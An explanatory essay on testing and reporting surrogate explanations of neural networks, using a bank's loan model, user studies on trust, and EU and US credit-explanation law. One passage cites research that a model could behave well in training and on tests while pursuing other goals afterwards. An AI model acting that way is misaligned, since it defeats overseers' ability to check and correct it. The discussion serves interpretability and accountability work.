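Suppose that group and record always go together in the two-feature example. If all the questions are about people as they are, the rule based on group and the rule based on record both have zero error, so the data can't distinguish them. Now suppose half of the questions are about what the network would output if only the person's group were different. The rule based on record still makes no errors, but the rule based on group gets all of these questions wrong, so its error is 50 percent.

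In this framework, an explanation is identifiable if it has a lower error than every other explanation, not counting those that differ from it only in ways the researcher has chosen to ignore. If at least one explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can reduce the number tied for the lowest error but never increase it. If several remain tied, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

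The paper attributes ties to two causes. Sometimes the researcher allows so many kinds of explanation that several fit the same outputs, and allowing fewer kinds helps. In other cases, the network has several pathways that can each produce the output alone. If a researcher switches one off, another may take over, so the first looks unimportant even though the network was using it. Separating such pathways requires more targeted interventions, and it is hard to know in advance which interventions will work.

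Like an agreement rate, the error needs a measure of uncertainty. It also needs a comparison with the error on networks that can't contain the supposed mechanism, such as copies with random weights. Twenty copies are enough for a basic test, because the probability that the explanation fits the trained network better than all twenty by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent.

The framework doesn't specify which questions to ask. A researcher could choose questions that favour a particular explanation, as long as the choice is public. Some researchers believe that a network carries out one true algorithm and that the goal should be to find it. According to the paper, they need identifiability even more than others do, because they can't claim to have found the true algorithm while an incompatible one fits equally well.

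### When matching outputs is enough

For many purposes, however, a surrogate doesn't need to capture the true mechanism. A broker who wants to know which clients a bank's network will approve only needs a surrogate that predicts its decisions well. The surrogate can use savings or something correlated with savings, as long as new clients resemble those in the test. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view that several incompatible explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict or control the network. They point out that Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

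The same view has come up in a dispute about interventions. Critics of one method for finding algorithms inside networks objected that it could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders answered that the explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. Both sides could be right, since they judged the explanations by different goals.

Auditing a policy also often requires only outputs, because a regulator can compare the network's decisions for different groups. In the two-feature example, the network predicts re-arrest for 90 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B. If the regulator objects to that difference, it doesn't matter that the network never uses the group. To learn whether the network would treat the same person differently in another group, the regulator has to change the person's group and run the network again, but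 still doesn't need to look inside it.

An applicant who wants to know how to get a loan needs this kind of test too. Suppose the network's decisions depend on savings alone, and a tree approves property owners only because most of them have high savings. The tree may predict the network's decisions very well, but an applicant who follows it and spends her savings on a flat will be refused.

Internal mechanisms matter most when people can't test the relevant inputs or want to alter the network. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour can fail when a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. Such a model could match a harmless one on every test and differ only afterwards. But Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods for studying mechanisms can detect such a model.

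## Reporting the claim to people who rely on it

Suppose the bank runs its three-line tree and its network on 1,000 applications, gets the same decision from both on 900, and reports that "the model is 90 percent explained". The 90 percent is only a share of applications, but the report sounds as if people understood nine tenths of how the network works. An auditor can't check the claim, because it doesn't mention a surrogate or a test. A loan officer doesn't learn when to use the tree, and a refused applicant can't tell whether the explanation holds for her own case. The bank needs a different sentence for each reader, but it can base all three on the same test records.

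### What a complete report contains

A complete report on the tree could look like this:

| Item | Loan example |
|---|---|
| Network | Version 4.2 |
| What counts as a match | Both models approve, or both refuse |
| Surrogate | A three-line tree that uses savings, property and years as a client |
| Domain | Applications from private customers in 2025, with 1,000 drawn at random and none used to build the tree |
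| Agreement rate | 900 of 1,000, or 90 percent (95 percent confidence interval 88 to 92) |
| Baseline | Approving everyone also matches on 900 |
| Matches for each decision | 850 of the network's 900 approvals and 50 of its 100 refusals |
| Worst group | Applicants under 25, with 32 matches in 80 (interval 30 to 51 percent) |
| Test of the mechanism | None |
| If the two models disagree | The bank withholds the tree's reason and looks for another |

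The version matters because the bank may retrain its network several times a year. If the bank used version 4.1 to refuse an applicant in March but tested the tree against version 4.2, the test doesn't cover her refusal.

The figure for the worst group can be misleading if the bank compared many groups. The lowest of twenty measured rates is probably a little below that group's true rate, just as the best of twenty trees looks better than it is. The bank should state how many groups it compared and test the worst one again on new applications.

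The last row affects more people than the 90 percent figure suggests. The tree approves 50 of the 100 applicants whom the network refuses, so it can't explain those refusals. It refuses the other 50, but also 50 applicants whom the network approves, so a path that ends in "refuse" matches the network's decision only half the time.

If the claim is about a set of features instead of a tree, the report lists the features and gives the precision instead of the agreement rate. It also needs to state the coverage and how the other features varied. The baseline is then the share of all applicants who get the same output.

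The auditor's version can be short, as long as it keeps the figures that count against the tree:

> A three-line decision tree made the same decision as version 4.2 of the network on 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen applications from 2025 (90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 88 to 92). Approving every application would also have matched the network on 900. The tree refused 50 of the 100 applications that the network refused, and it matched the network for only 32 of 80 applicants under 25. We have not tested whether the network uses the same features as the tree.

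### How people use imperfect explanations

The loan officer will use the tree without checking any of this, so it helps to know how people use explanations that are partly wrong. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 200 people could predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. The AI sorted the curves into two classes according to a short peak or valley, which was hard to spot among similar bumps. A coloured band showed participants which part of the curve supposedly mattered. One group saw the band in exactly the right place, while the other groups saw it shifted so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it covered the right part. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without.

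In the second round, people with perfect bands correctly predicted 69 percent of the AI's decisions. People whose bands were 85 percent right predicted 62.5 percent, and the other two groups predicted 54.4 and 52.5 percent, where guessing would give 50. Bands that were 70 percent right were therefore almost useless. The 85 percent group scored 6.6 percentage points below the group with perfect bands, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 14.8 points below to 1.7 points above, so the experiment can't settle whether an explanation that is about 90 percent correct works nearly as well as a perfect one.

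It also tested a different kind of error from the tree's. Every band in the 85 percent group was slightly misplaced, whereas a tree with 90 percent agreement gives the network's output in nine cases out of ten and the wrong output in the other. People may learn more easily from nine correct examples and one wrong one than from ten that are all slightly off, or they may not notice the wrong one.

Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. In the 70 percent group, 40 percent of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37 percent of people in the 55 percent group, although nobody in either group predicted more than three quarters of its decisions. A bank will therefore learn little about whether the tree helps its loan officers by asking them. It would do better to show them new applications and count how many of the network's decisions they predict correctly.

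Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, studied trust instead of understanding. Their 286 participants judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, then judged the same tweets again while seeing a system's answers. The system was right on 97, 76 or 3 percent of tweets, depending on the group. Some participants also saw four words highlighted in each tweet, either the words that mattered most to the system or words picked at random.

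To check the highlights, the researchers ran each system on the four words alone. Each system repeated its original answer at least 97 percent of the time when given the words that mattered, and 72 to 77 percent of the time when given random words. Anyone who saw a figure of 75 percent without knowing that random words could produce it might have thought the random highlights explained quite a lot.

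The system's accuracy had the largest effect on how much people said they trusted it. Faithful highlights did not raise reported trust in any group, and random highlights lowered it for the system that was right on 76 percent of tweets. But when the most accurate system made a mistake, participants who saw faithful highlights switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one in 36 percent of opportunities, compared with 6 percent without highlights. Each participant had at most one such opportunity, and Papenmeier and colleagues call their results on behaviour ambiguous, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

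An experiment on bird identification provides firmer evidence of a similar effect. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people, 83 of them experts, to identify 12 birds alone and then again with advice from an AI that was right on six. The AI explained its advice either in a sentence about the bird's appearance or with three similar photos. The researchers counted the photos as a correct explanation if all three showed the species the AI had named, even if that species was wrong.

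When the AI's advice was right, non-experts who had first given a wrong answer switched to the AI's answer 26 percentage points more often with correct photos than with incorrect ones. Correct photos did harm when the advice was wrong. Experts who had first identified the bird correctly kept their answer only 29 percent of the time with correct photos, compared with 57 percent with incorrect ones. The experts seem to have taken mismatched photos as a sign that something was off, while matching photos made a wrong answer more convincing. With sentences instead of photos, the differences were small and not statistically significant.

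If the network wrongly refuses somebody, a faithful explanation may make the loan officer more confident in the refusal, even when the tree's agreement rate is high. People who are unsure of the answer themselves may be especially vulnerable. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a user study with language models, such people seemed most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short summary of the model's reasoning. A loan officer rarely knows who will repay, so the bank should report the network's accuracy alongside the tree's agreement rate and explain that they are different things.

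### Stating a percentage

Research on a related figure, the accuracy of an AI system, suggests that telling the loan officer the tree matches the network 90 percent of the time would change little by itself. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, describe an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people predicted whether someone would want a second date. Without a stated accuracy, people's final answers matched the system's about 75 percent of the time. Telling them that the system was 60 or 70 percent accurate made no difference, and telling them it was 90 or 95 percent accurate raised agreement only to about 80 percent. Once people had seen how well the system did, the stated accuracy no longer had an effect. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar finding from other work, where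 observed accuracy affected people's decisions more than the AI's stated confidence.

He and colleagues suspected people didn't understand the percentage. They gave 281 participants a loan prediction task with a system that was 75 percent accurate, and explained the figure to some of them by comparing it with something familiar. The comparisons did not help people rely on the system when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong. A second experiment with 248 people, who each saw comparisons from several areas of life, had the same result. He and colleagues think participants overestimated their own skill at predicting loans, which a clearer explanation of the percentage wouldn't correct.

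Readers can struggle to compare risks written as "1 in 10", a format often recommended over "10 percent". He and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated a risk of 1 in 100 at 3.5 on a seven-point scale and a risk of 1 in 900 at 3.1, even though the first is nine times as large. Comparing the risks to the odds of drawing a red ball from a jar lowered both ratings by a point and left the gap between them unchanged. In another experiment they cite, comparisons helped people with good number skills tell apart risks of 1 in 110, 1 in 770 and 1 in 5,390, but did not help people with poor number skills. Part of the difficulty may be that the second number changes, and a larger one means a smaller risk. The bank can avoid this by using the same total for every figure a reader has to compare, such as 50 in 100 and 94 in 100.

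Another advantage of counts is that the writer has to decide what to count. "Ten percent wrong" could refer to applications, refusals or explanations, but "the network approves 50 of every 100 people the tree refuses" is clearly about refusals.

Vague warnings are a poor substitute for numbers. In Morrison and colleagues' experiment, it made no significant difference whether an explanation used words like "definitely" or "might be". *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes research in which hedged wording made people more suspicious of right and wrong answers alike, so they accepted fewer answers but their decisions were no more accurate.

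Telling people where the errors are seems to work better. Cabrera et al. (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people descriptions of the groups of cases in which an AI tended to fail, and found that this could make their joint decisions more accurate. The reason was partly unexpected, because people did not consistently correct the AI's errors in those groups but relied on it more in all the other cases. If loan officers react the same way, a warning about applicants under 25 will make them trust the tree more for older applicants, so the bank needs to be sure that the tree is reliable for them.

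The loan officer's version of the sentence should therefore contain instructions and very few figures:

> The tree on your screen is meant only as a guide to approvals. When it predicts an approval, the network approves the applicant in 94 of 100 cases. When it predicts a refusal, the network refuses in only 50 of 100, so the tree's reason for a refusal is never suitable to give to a customer. The tree is not meant to be used for applicants under 25. If the tree and the network differ, the tree may be wrong, so the difference is not a reason to overturn the network's decision. Neither model can predict with certainty who will repay.

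The network approves 850 of the 900 people the tree approves, or about 94 percent. This rate is high mainly because the network approves 90 percent of everyone, but the officer doesn't need to know that to follow the instructions.

### What the applicant is entitled to know

The law gives a refused applicant a right to certain information from the bank. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the customer in the Austrian case about a €10-a-month phone contract had a good credit score, so the score didn't explain the refusal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person in her position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. According to datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the information must go beyond general principles and relate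 to the individual case, including how changes in the data might have affected the result.

A bank that sent the same three-line tree to everyone it refused would probably fall short of this. The word "actually" is also a problem for surrogates. If the network uses savings and the tree uses something correlated with savings, the tree describes a procedure the bank never applied, even if the two agree on every applicant. The judgment didn't concern a surrogate, so a court has yet to decide whether one could be good enough.

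A company cannot refuse to answer a customer just because its model is a trade secret. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the company must show the protected information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The EU's AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The system's supplier must also give customers, such as banks, enough information to interpret the output, including the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. This means the accuracy of the network itself, and the Act doesn't require the supplier to report a surrogate's agreement rate.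 The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. These reasons let people improve their credit or correct a mistake in their records. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed in *Circular 2022-03* that the requirement also applies to lenders who use complex algorithms. In a footnote, the CFPB added that explanations produced after a model's training only approximate the model, and that lenders must still be able to validate those explanations. This came closer than any of the other rules to requiring a test of a surrogate.

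The CFPB withdrew the circular, including its explicit remark about validation, on May 12, 2025. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. The official commentary on Regulation B also requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender that relies on a surrogate still has to make sure that the surrogate's features are the ones the network uses.

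For the refused applicant, then, the bank should leave the tree aside and test a reason on the network itself. Suppose it finds that low savings and a recent missed payment have a high precision for refusals. It checks this on 200 new applications with both features, of which the network refuses 190. It then changes each fact in the applicant's own file and runs the network again. The letter could read:

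> We refused your application because your savings are low and you missed a payment in the past year. Our system refused 190 of 200 other applicants for whom both facts were true, compared with about 20 in every 200 applicants overall. We also tested changes to your application, and the system would have approved it without the missed payment, or with savings between €6,000 and €20,000. If either fact is wrong, you can tell us and a member of staff will look at your application again.

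The first figure, which concerns other people, gives the applicant reason to think that the two facts usually lead to a refusal, though someone with the same facts may get a loan. The tests on her own file show whether the explanation holds for her. If removing the missed payment had made no difference, the bank would have had to look for a different reason, such as a past bankruptcy that might have been enough for a refusal without the missed payment.

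The range of savings may be more useful to her than a single amount. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people relied more on an AI when they saw the ranges of values that would change its decision than when they saw no explanation. The increase when they saw single values was not statistically significant. The benefit of ranges disappeared when the researchers hid important features, so the letter should not leave out a fact that matters. More reliance is good only if the explanation is right. The bank should therefore test several amounts within the range, because a network's output can change more than once as savings rise.

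The letter doesn't promise approval next time, since the bank may have retrained the network by then. For some applicants, particularly those close to the cut-off, the bank won't find a short reason with high precision. It should give them a longer list of facts or have a person review the decision, instead of using the tree.

### Is there a required percentage?

None of these laws sets a minimum agreement rate or precision, and neither did the CFPB's circular. A bank therefore can't defend a poor explanation by claiming that it meets a legal threshold of 90 percent.

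Technical standards don't give a number either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. One of the four, explanation accuracy, is that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the process that led to it. NIST distinguishes this from the accuracy of the decision but doesn't define how accurate an explanation has to be, and companies don't have to follow the principles. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification that the international standards bodies published in 2025, gives guidance on which methods of explanation suit which aims but doesn't set a minimum accuracy for the result.

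A regulator would find it hard to choose a single number. The tree that matches the network on 90 percent of inputs fails for half of the refused applicants, but requiring 99 percent agreement might force banks to use trees that nobody can read. The regulator would also have to decide what the number should measure. An agreement rate limits only the average error over a domain. Rao distinguishes this from the largest error on any input, and suggests using the largest error where safety is critical.

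The court's judgment requires an explanation of the decision about one person. It doesn't require an explanation of the whole model that is both simple and completely faithful, which Rao considers impossible for some models. Rao's results show that an explanation for a small region of inputs can be much simpler than one for the whole model. A regulator could set a similar requirement for a bank without picking a threshold, by making it test each refusal letter on the network and publish how often the test fails.

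### Summaries of predictions

Rudin would also call surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, because she thinks an explanation should reflect what the model computes. To show how loosely people use the word "explanation", she presents two maps of the parts of a photo that a network supposedly relied on. The map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which part of the photo the network used, but not how the network used it.

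Baer and colleagues' results give some support to her distinction. With perfect bands, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80 percent of the AI's decisions, but only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern it used. Nine described a wrong one, though some of them may have understood the pattern and been unable to put it into words. Even so, predicting a model and knowing how it works appear to be separate skills in people, just as a surrogate can match a model's outputs without working the same way, so it makes sense to have separate words for them.

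The new name would not prevent every misunderstanding. The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment had understood a warning that the explanations described correlations, and many still trusted a model that used race and gender. The heading "summary of predictions" gives less information than that warning. It could also make the tree sound more reliable than it is, since people expect a summary to be accurate, if incomplete, and this one is wrong about half of the network's refusals. The tree should still be reported with its agreement rate, its baseline and the group for which it performs worst.

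The name "summary of predictions" also doesn't fit every method that tolerates exceptions. The reason in the applicant's letter has a precision of 95 percent, so it is not exact, but the bank tested it on the network and checked what happened when her own facts changed. Calling it a summary of predictions would understate the evidence for it, as it would for a surrogate whose internal steps researchers have confirmed by intervening on the original model.

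The name Rudin suggests is a good default when the bank has compared only the surrogate's outputs with the network's. The bank could label the tree "Summary of the network's decisions in 2025" and keep the word "explanation" for reasons it has tested by changing the facts in an application. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her is still legally entitled to an answer about her own application, whatever the bank calls the tree.
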